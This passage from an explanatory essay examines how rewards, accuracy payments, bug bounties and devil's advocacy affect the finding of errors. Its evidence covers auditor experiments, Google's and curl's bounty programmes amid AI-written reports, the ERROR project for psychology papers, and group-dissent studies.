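The overall difference is about five percentage points against the reward, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −24 to 13, so the reward could have had no average effect or even helped. The result for the most serious red flag is worrying, since 14 of 20 unrewarded auditors wanted more work, compared with 8 of 18 rewarded ones. With so few people, that could also be chance.

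The claim that the reward backfired rests on an indirect effect. The researchers asked auditors how they would rank among their colleagues if they consistently received the rating they had just been given. Rewarded auditors gave much higher answers (8.7 out of 10, compared with 4.9), and auditors who gave higher answers were less likely to want more work, after controlling for the reward. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about these auditors may explain their reluctance. In addition, the question measures how valuable the rating seemed, not whether auditors felt lucky or wanted to stop.

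Other results fit the explanation better. Rewarded auditors expected the manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they would rate it themselves, while unrewarded auditors expected the opposite. The reward didn't impair auditors' judgment, since both groups saw a greater inconsistency when the fall was larger. But seeing a greater inconsistency was associated with wanting more work only among unrewarded auditors (a correlation of 0.37, compared with −0.06 among rewarded auditors). As the red flag grew from minor to severe, the share of auditors who planned to mention it to their manager rose from 31% to 79% in the unrewarded group, but only from 44% to 53% in the rewarded group.

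The student results are the most useful test of whether a reward made auditors feel that they had already proved their skepticism and could relax. If it did, it should have had the same effect on students, but students who had not yet learned to expect criticism weren't surprised by the praise, and it encouraged them. This also fits Peecher's suggestion that auditors learn on the job to avoid false alarms. However, students differ from auditors in many ways, and the second experiment is a weak replication of the first because it split only 36 professionals between two conditions.

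The third experiment is limited in a more practical way, because it showed only that consistent support helps students, who had responded well even to a single reward. It did not test auditors who have already learned to be wary, and they need that support most.

Evidence from working auditors is mostly correlational. In the first experiment, auditors who said their real managers would reward a fruitless inquiry were more motivated to be skeptical. The University of Georgia's *Empowered auditors make for more efficient audits* describes a study in which 144 early-career auditors examined the accounts of a company that had committed fraud. Those who felt more empowered were more likely to find the fraud and spent no more time looking. But being skilled may make auditors feel more empowered. The study also included no honest company, so it could not measure false alarms.

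Consistent support also depends on who the supervisors are. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey in which 127 auditors evaluated a junior colleague's reasonable but fruitless inquiry. Those who expected their own boss to approve of the inquiry gave higher ratings. So did those who tended to suspend judgment, but this result is less certain because the earlier version of the rewards paper, which appears to report the same survey, found no effect of supervisors' general skepticism.

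### Deciding whether to follow up a doubt

Suppose following up a doubt about an item costs a checker $10 in unpaid time and lost goodwill, and nobody will ever notice an error the checker misses. Without a reward, a checker who cares only about money will never follow up a doubt.

Now suppose the employer pays $50 for each error found. If p is the probability that the doubt is right, following it up is worthwhile when 50p is more than 10, which means p must be above 20%.

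An employer could instead pay for accuracy, with $50 for each error found and $50 for each sound item left alone. If a doubtful item has probability p of being wrong and following up costs the checker $10, the checker can expect to earn 50p − 10 dollars by following up and 50(1 − p) dollars by letting the item pass. Following up earns more only when p is above 60%.

A third option is to pay the checker $15 for following up any doubt that was reasonable at the time, even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the supervisor counts a doubt as reasonable if it has at least a 10% chance of being right. Since $15 is more than $10, the checker follows up every such doubt.

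Suppose a checker has 100 doubts. Forty have a 5% chance of being right, 40 have a 25% chance and 20 have a 75% chance, so about 27 are real errors. Each error found saves the employer $1,000, and each follow-up costs the employer $100 in delays and staff time.

| Payment | Minimum chance of an error | Doubts followed up | Errors found | False alarms | Employer's gain before paying the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
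| None | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $50 per error found | 20% | 60 | 25 | 35 | $19,000 |
| $300 per error found | 3% | 100 | 27 | 73 | $17,000 |
| $50 per correct decision | 60% | 20 | 15 | 5 | $13,000 |
| $15 per reasonable inquiry | 10% | 60 | 25 | 35 | $19,000 |

Paying more per error eventually does harm. When the payment rises from $50 to $300, the checker finds two more errors but raises 38 more false alarms, because being wrong costs the checker only $10 of effort.

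Checkers paid for accuracy raise the fewest false alarms but miss ten errors that were worth finding. The payment treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, but the employer loses far more from a missed error. Paying $550 for each error found and $50 for each sound item left alone would correct this, because checkers would then follow up any doubt that had more than a 10% chance of being right.

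The outcome effect works like the accuracy payment. If a find improves an auditor's rating by the equivalent of $50 and a fruitless inquiry lowers it by the same amount, the auditor follows up only doubts with more than a 60% chance of revealing an error, which are 20 of the 60 worthwhile ones. If Marshall and colleagues are right, contrary to Brazel and colleagues, that finds are rewarded and fruitless inquiries aren't penalized, the cutoff is 20% and the auditor pursues all 60.

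In the example, the checker's doubts are fixed, but pay can also make people look harder, as it did with the typos. They may then find new doubts and better evidence about old ones.

### When most alarms are false

In the example, paying for reasonable inquiry works no matter how often the inquiries find nothing. An experiment with practising auditors suggests that people don't always respond this way. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (2020), Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues had auditors respond to red flags raised by data-analysis software. They varied how often the flags were false alarms and whether the auditors consistently received rewards for skepticism.

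Consistent rewards made auditors more skeptical overall, which supports the idea that repeated praise works on professionals when a single reward may not. But when the software had a higher false-alarm rate, skepticism was low and the rewards did not raise it.

Auditors may have doubted that anyone would keep rewarding them for chasing flags that were usually wrong, or they may have thought the work pointless. Either way, their reluctance may have been reasonable, since an auditor who ignores a flag with a 5% chance of being right is doing what the employer in the example would want. The experiment measured auditors' skepticism, and more skepticism is an improvement only if the flags are worth following up. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend both rewarding skepticism and adjusting the software to raise fewer false alarms. The adjustment seems more important, since the rewards didn't work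 without it.

### Paying for accuracy

The way an employer presents payment for accuracy can change how much evidence checkers need before they report an error, even though such payment should discourage false alarms. In *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, Hong and Shields (2022) asked online workers to play the auditor of a company that had labelled all its bags as cooling bags, although about half were heating bags. Each bag contained red and white balls, and heating bags tended to have more red ones. For each of 100 bags, the worker decided whether to test the label.

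Half the workers were offered $2, plus a $2 bonus if at least two thirds of their decisions were correct. The others were offered $4, minus a $2 penalty if more than a third were wrong, so both groups would get the same pay for the same accuracy.

Workers offered the bonus tested 54.7% of the bags, compared with 50.1% for those threatened with the penalty. They needlessly tested 39.4% of the correctly labelled bags, compared with 33.8%. Judging from the averages, they also caught slightly more of the wrong labels, about 71% compared with 67%, but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups were about equally good at telling wrong labels from correct ones, so talk of a bonus seems only to have made workers more willing to test a bag.

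The effect is small and not very robust. Hong and Shields excluded 20 of the 196 workers for inconsistent answers, and the difference in false alarms was no longer significant when those workers were included. Every worker was offered a payment that depended on accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether such payments help. The image task in Ho and colleagues' study is better evidence that they help.

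The larger obstacle is that somebody must know the right answer before checkers can be paid for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that solved this by repeating auditors' pollution measurements. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors. The plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than honest measurements would cost. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit.

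For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new system, so better auditors can't be the whole explanation. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

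The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the accuracy payments contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the payments helped in the second year. Many of these auditors also had a financial reason to report false readings, which the new system removed. This was the main problem, and it differs from a reviewer overlooking a flaw.

A pollution reading is fairly easy to check by repeating it, but a second peer review wouldn't show how many errors the paper contained. When the full set of errors is unknown, an employer can mix in some items with known answers and pay for accuracy on those. Ho and colleagues did this with their audio clips, telling workers that five of the ten would be checked but not which five. This gives checkers a reason to be careful with every item, but only while they can't tell which ones count.

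## Do open bounties find errors that reviewers miss?

In an open bounty, an organisation offers to pay anyone who reports a valid error. It doesn't need to know the right answers in advance, because it only has to judge the errors people report. Unlike a bonus for an assigned checker, a bounty pays nothing for a search that finds no errors. The organisation also doesn't choose who searches, so people with skills its staff lack may come forward.

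Software companies are the main users of bounties, mostly for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. A valid report on released software usually describes something the developers' own reviews and tests had missed, so bounties do find some errors that reviewers don't. It is harder to tell what share of the errors they find, or whether the company would find more by spending the same money another way.

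### From report to payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google runs its programmes. Someone outside the company reports a suspected vulnerability. Google's security engineers assess how serious the problem is and how good the report is, and pass any real bugs to the teams responsible for the product. They also merge reports of the same bug. A published table lists the maximum reward for each type of bug, but Google's reviewers set the actual amount, which depends partly on how easily an attacker could exploit the bug.

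Google paid bug bounties to 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. But most reports don't lead to a bug, and the vast majority of newcomers never find one.

### What higher rewards bought

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase was largest for bugs in the most important targets, called Tier 0, and the lowest tier got no increase. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 valid bugs from 487 people.

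| | Bugs per month, before | Bugs per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The elasticity is the percentage rise in reported bugs divided by the percentage rise in the average payment. Overall, payments rose by 177% and reported bugs by 37%, so doubling the payment would increase the number of reported bugs by about a fifth. The elasticity was much higher for exceptional reports and for Tier 0 bugs. The paper's figures imply that people reported about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it.

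The evidence that the reward caused these changes is strongest for Tier 0 bugs, for which a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 gave a p-value of 0.03. For all bugs together, the estimated jump was 10 a month, with a confidence interval from −8 to 28. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that autumn, the total no longer rose, but the number of high-value bugs still did. Two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant rise in any type of bug.

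The elasticities are rough because the average payment depends on which bugs people report as well as on how generous the rewards are. That average rose by 76% even in the two programmes that had not changed their rewards.

Higher rewards did not increase the number of people submitting a first report each month, but they seem to have attracted better newcomers. A small group of those who joined after the change found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Existing participants also found more of the high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are hobbyists or users who stumble on a bug, and that a higher reward mainly influences professionals. Some of the professionals may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of the work that Google gained.

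An older study of HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organisations, also found that programmes with higher rewards received more reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) found that many of those programmes nevertheless received fewer vulnerability reports over time. One likely reason is that people find the easiest bugs first.

### Would hired staff have found more?

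Before the increase, Google was paying about $53,000 a month for 35 bugs, or roughly $640,000 a year for 425 bugs. That would probably pay for only a few security engineers, and each would have to find a hundred or more bugs a year to match that total. This comparison makes the bounty look better than it is, because it leaves out the engineers who assess the reports and Google's special grants and events. But it does show a real advantage of a bounty, which is that it doesn't pay searchers who find nothing.

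Each additional bug cost Google much more than the average bug. After raising its rewards, Google paid about $148,000 more and received 13 more bugs each month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional bug cost about $11,500, because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported at the old rates. The higher rewards may still have been worth the money, since more of the bugs were serious.

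None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Google's software contains. The study also compares a high reward with a low one, and has no group of similar products without a bounty. Google's engineers might have found many of the same bugs a few months later. Wang and colleagues call this a major open question. Answering it would take an experiment, such as one that offered bounties on a random half of a company's products and spent the same money on internal review of the other half.

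The study also counts only valid bugs, so it can't show how many more invalid reports the higher rewards attracted. Invalid reports can be the most expensive part of a bounty.

### The cost of a valid finding

Let B be the bounty, t the cost of assessing one report and v the share of reports that are valid. The organisation has to assess 1/v reports for every valid one, so each valid finding costs

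B + t/v

If the bounty is $500 and each report costs $100 to assess, each valid finding costs $900 when a quarter of the reports are valid and $2,500 when only 5% are. In the second case, the organisation spends four times as much on assessing reports as on rewards.

| Bounty | Cost of assessing a report | Share of reports that are valid | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | 25% | $900 |
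| $500 | $100 | 5% | $2,500 |
| $0 | $100 | 5% | $2,000 |
| $500 | $20 | 5% | $900 |

Abolishing the reward saves little when most reports are invalid, unless it also leads people to send fewer reports. Making reports cheaper to assess can save much more. Requiring a short working demonstration of each bug might cut t from $100 to $20, which would bring the cost back to $900 even if only 5% of reports were still valid.

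The bounty also affects which reports people send. Suppose writing up a suspected bug takes $50 worth of time. For a $500 reward, that is worth doing if the chance of being right is above 10%. If an AI system can write the report for $1, it is worth doing at any chance above 0.2%. Cheap writing would therefore fill the programme with reports that are unlikely to be right, even if nobody became worse at finding bugs.

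### How curl lost its bounty

The bounty programme for curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, has the best public record. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and current leader, has published the programme's figures on his blog for years, including in *The pressure* (2026).

The bounty began in April 2019. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), it had received 477 reports by October 2024, of which 73, or about 15%, were real vulnerabilities. Rewards averaged $1,220 and ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid them in later years.

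Most reports were invalid long before AI contributed much to the problem. In Stenberg's tally after six years, 78 of 520 reports were vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports. The other 327, more than 60% of the total, were wrong or irrelevant in some other way.

The share of valid reports then fell sharply, to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blames both AI slop and less obvious cases in which AI had misled the people reporting. If we assume that each report costs $100 to assess, the cost per valid finding rose from about $1,900 to $3,200. The real increase was probably larger, because a long, plausible report can take a long time to refute.

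Stenberg tried other remedies first. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. He also considered charging a fee to discourage reports that were unlikely to succeed. In the example above, a $25 fee would raise the chance of success needed to make a report worth sending from 0.2% to about 5%. But he thought international payments and refunds would create too much work, and a fee could put off people who had found a real problem.

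The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would stop people from sending made-up reports.

### Better reports, and too many of them

At first the number of reports fell substantially. In March, curl went back to taking them through HackerOne, still without rewards, and the number rose again, but this time the reports were mostly good. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15% to 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. In what he calls an unscientific poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

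Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the bounty for the improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, he replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The earlier flood of reports is also hard to blame on money alone. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports in 2025. Once AI tools had improved, people sent curl more reports without a reward than they had ever sent with one. Some of them probably want credit for a published vulnerability, which can help a career.

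With no bounty and 15% of reports valid, each valid finding would cost curl about $670 at the same assumed $100 per report. Curl was now doing very well by this measure, but the formula doesn't account for how many reports a small team can handle, or for the fix and public advisory that each confirmed vulnerability needs. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on reports.

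The project therefore stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from it, but couldn't rule out that attackers had gained an advantage. The reports kept coming afterwards. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that others can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix reaches users, a risk he accepts only for less serious vulnerabilities.

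Larger programmes have also struggled. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting reports in spring 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026), 80% of the programme's money had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne, which announced the pause, argued that this balance had to change now that finding flaws was easier.

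In March 2026, Google's open-source bounty programme began to require stronger proof for reports, such as a demonstration in an automated testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). But on October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme until 2027, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that the programme is fairly narrow and that Google's other bounties remain open. Google cut some of its Chrome rewards earlier in the year and raised those for Android. It still expected to pay out more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, as SecurityWeek (2026) reports.

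In 2026, Google was receiving mostly invalid reports, while curl had more good ones than it could process. This may be because Google was still offering up to $31,337 per bug, whereas curl was offering nothing. A reward that large could make it worth sending even reports that are very unlikely to be valid. But the two programmes cover different software and may judge validity differently, so this is only a guess.

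### When the developers run the scanner

Developers can also scan their own code with AI tools instead of waiting for outsiders to do it. Stenberg reports that scans with several AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months before May 2026, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Some of these bugs must have been in code that bounty hunters had been free to search, so the bounty had missed them. We can't say how many it missed, because developers keep adding new code.

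These tools raise false alarms as well. In May 2026, Stenberg received a report from a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. A working demonstration would not have settled the dispute over those three, because the disagreement was about whether the behaviour was a flaw.

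A later scan with another Anthropic tool produced 45 findings. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, while another 36 were ordinary bugs and four were of no use. One of those four recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The valid share, v, depends on what counts as valid. It is 11% under a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities, but 91% if ordinary bugs also count.

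This tool also found what Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, under very specific conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Nobody received a bounty because curl no longer offered one.

A company that scans its own code first can stop paying outside researchers for bugs its scanner can find. It can also choose when it gets those findings and avoid duplicate reports. Its bounty would then pay mainly for bugs that take unusual skill or knowledge to find. Reports of these bugs also increased the most in response to Google's higher rewards in 2024.

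### A bounty for psychology papers

The ERROR project pays reviewers to look for errors in published research. Malte Elson of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan, then at the University of Leipzig, launched it in February 2024, according to Horizons' *Mistakes for sale* (2024). The University of Bern's *ERROR* page lists a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs over four years. Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a retraction or a major correction.

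ERROR chooses important papers, finds suitable reviewers and pays them a base fee even if they find nothing, so despite its name it is not an open bounty in the software sense. It needs the authors' consent, because only they can provide the underlying data and code, and it pays them too if their work proves reliable. The organisers justify the base fee by arguing, reasonably, that looking for errors in other people's research brings little reward and can do the searcher a lot of harm, so few people would search on the chance of a bonus.

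The fee shifts the cost of fruitless searches from the reviewer to the project. If one paper in four contained an error worth the full bonus, the project would pay four 1,000-franc fees and one 2,500-franc bonus for each such error, or 6,500 francs in total. At full rates, the budget would cover 250 reviews if no reviewer found anything and 71 if every reviewer earned the maximum bonus, before any payments to authors or running costs.

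Unlike an open bounty, ERROR can estimate what share of papers contain errors that a careful reviewer can find, because it chooses which papers to examine and records the ones that pass. That estimate will probably be too low for psychology as a whole, because authors who suspect serious problems in their analysis have good reason to decline, and those who have lost their data can't take part.

In one ERROR review, Will Lowe checked a 2018 study by Hehman and colleagues that linked the use of lethal force by US police to racial bias in the surrounding region. He reproduced the analysis, and in January 2025 ERROR announced that he had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. It recommended that the authors seek a correction. They took the finding well and discussed it publicly.

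The journal's reviewers had missed this error, but the bonus may have contributed little to Lowe's success. Unlike most peer reviewers, he had the authors' materials, a single task and a fee for his time, and any of these could explain why he found the error.

In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues also want to compare ERROR's running costs with the cost of leaving papers unchecked, including grants for further research that builds on flawed results. That could show whether the program as a whole pays for itself. To find out what the bonus adds, ERROR would have to give some reviewers the same data, code and base fee without the bonus.

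## Does a designated devil's advocate expose errors?

Most of the checkers described so far work alone, but groups also have to catch mistakes. For example, an audit team settles on an explanation for an odd figure, and an editorial board decides whether a paper is sound. Members who agree may stop looking for problems, and a member with a doubt may keep quiet to avoid delaying the group.

Some techniques try to prevent this by making sure somebody disagrees. In devil's advocacy, one member must argue against the favoured view, whatever that member believes. This is meant to overcome a reluctance to look for faults. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent must also argue for a counter-plan, which is meant to make the group consider alternatives. Suppose a company wants to build a factory abroad. A devil's advocate would look for reasons why the plan might fail. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent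 might also argue for expanding the factory at home, so that managers have to compare the assumptions behind both plans.

Authentic dissent comes from someone who really holds the opposing view, and is meant to make the majority doubt its position and reconsider. A group can't assign authentic dissent, but it can recruit people who disagree and let them speak. The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and authentic dissent. In 1587 it created the original devil's advocate, an official who argued against candidates for sainthood, and it abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud.

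### Compared with no opponent

Research on these techniques began with Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counts 52 studies over the next 50 years. Experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Most groups in the experiments were made up of students, although *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) used middle managers.

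*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group decisions. Studies often compare these techniques with an expert-based approach, in which the group works from expert advice that nobody is assigned to attack. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared all three methods on a case problem. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either of the other methods. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups. Those with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions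 but took longer to produce them.

These results bear only indirectly on error detection. A business case usually has no answer key, so someone has to rate the quality of a recommendation. Much of the early research used tasks with correct answers, but Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, point out that it relied on a single kind of task, in which people learn to predict a figure from several cues. That differs a lot from finding a fault in a document. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that the techniques impose a structure on the discussion, which could help by itself.

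*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested devil's advocacy by having groups solve a murder mystery with a known answer. Each member held a critical clue that the others lacked. Groups with a devil's advocate reached better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is better hidden.

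It is unclear how much the advocates in the murder mystery opposed their groups. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, they were told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. A good chairperson might do the same without opposing anybody. The researchers did not observe the advocates, so the gain may have come from drawing out clues rather than from arguing against the group's favourite suspect.

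### The same words, with and without the role

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, is the best-known critic of devil's advocacy. She suspected that people respond differently to an opponent who is playing a role, and ran two experiments to test this. She describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer to agree on compensation for pain and suffering. The case was written so that everyone would favour a low sum, and everyone did. The messages participants saw from the others were scripted. Some participants learned that the other three agreed with them. Others learned that one member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical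 in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers recorded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase, and which side it favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, which suggests that the advocate helped them convince themselves they had been right.

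The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would do as well as a sincere dissenter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the dissenting arguments from a script. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one who the group knew disagreed with the arguments, one who the group knew agreed with them, and one whose beliefs the group did not know. Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could.

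Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocate conditions. The advocate's real opinion made no significant difference. Even an advocate who everyone knew believed the argument did worse than a dissenter who used the same words without being asked.

Neither experiment measured whether participants reached the right answer. Injury compensation has no correct amount, and a longer list of solutions may not contain a better final choice. The results are evidence about how people think after hearing an objection, which is at most one step towards finding an error. An auditor, for example, could weigh both sides of a fraudulent account and still accept it.

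Nemeth's experiments contradict the favourable ones less than they seem to. Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, while Waddell and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with no assigned opponent. An assigned opponent could easily be worse than a real one and better than none. This is consistent with *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019), which describes role-playing as "less effective" than authentic dissent. Nemeth's first experiment is harder to reconcile with the favourable results, because the advocate seems to have hardened people's views.

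### When members really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared genuine dissent with the assigned dissent of a devil's advocate in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

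The experiment measured how one-sidedly groups searched for information, but not what they found. Groups tend to look for evidence that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look at the evidence against it. This bias matters for checking because an audit team that asks only for documents supporting the client's explanation is unlikely to discover that the explanation is false.

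Real and assigned dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that contained real disagreement and used a devil's advocate, possibly because the procedure kept the discussion open long enough for the real dissenter to be heard. Less escalation is not always an improvement, however, since a course that has lost money so far may still be the better choice.

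Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) ran a study that is more useful here, because the task had a right answer and they varied disagreement separately from whether anyone in the group already knew it. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones. The others each had four good points and six bad ones.

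No member could tell alone that candidate C was the best. Each member knew all four good points of each weaker candidate but only two of the six bad ones, with the other four divided between the other two members. Each also knew all three of C's bad points but only three of the seven good ones, so the weaker candidates looked better than C. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. To find the right answer, members had to share information that counted against their own first choices.

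Each student first chose a candidate alone. The researchers used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and told every group that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
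| Everyone had all the information from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The second row shows that groups did better when their members disagreed, even though all of them were wrong. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups without it talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one unanimous group, the members stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts.

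The evidence for this effect is thin. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 for the difference between 7% and 26%, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.065. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus did not find the effect. Of the groups given information meant to split them into two camps, 12% chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups whose information pointed everyone to the same wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say this way of creating disagreement had not worked well, so they formed groups from people's actual choices.

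The much larger gain from having someone who favoured the right candidate has stronger statistical support, but its cause is less certain. In a pretest, only 9 of 83 students picked candidate C from the partial information. The experimenters could not assign that preference at random, so the people who held it may have been better judges in general.

All the hidden-profile groups also started with a wrong majority or no majority, so dissent had little chance to do harm. Testing groups that start with a correct majority would measure how often dissent leads people to abandon a sound decision, which is the equivalent of a false alarm. Without such groups, we can't tell from these results whether dissent helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones or only makes them less willing to accept their first answer.

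### Why a role may count for less

An audience has a logical reason to discount an assigned opponent. Suppose a committee considers 100 proposals, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A member who objects only when worried might object to 12 of the flawed proposals and 8 of the sound ones. When this member objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to 60%. An assigned opponent, whether a person or an AI system told to argue one side, objects to all 100, so the chance of a flaw stays at 20% and the committee can learn only from the opponent's arguments.

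This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Nemeth's conditions the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the arguments. That advocate's opposition gave the group as much information as a sincere dissenter's did, but had less effect. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind. If so, asking someone to play the role itself makes their dissent somewhat less effective, though the evidence for this comes from one condition in one experiment.

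Discounting should matter less when the group can check the objection. If a critic points out that the patients in a table add up to 94 when the text says 100, members can recount the patients in the table without knowing whether the critic is sincere. Deciding how much to compensate a stranger for pain is a matter of judgment, so a speaker's conviction may carry more weight. This might explain why an assigned advocate helped with a murder mystery, where members could compare clues, but not with a compensation claim. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

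A role-player might also argue badly because they don't try hard or don't believe the argument. That can't explain Nemeth's results, since everyone used the same script, but it could easily happen in a real meeting. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a more demanding exercise where people spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then face questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter. This suggests that effort may make up for some of what role-playing lacks, though she offers the exercise as an example, not a tested result.

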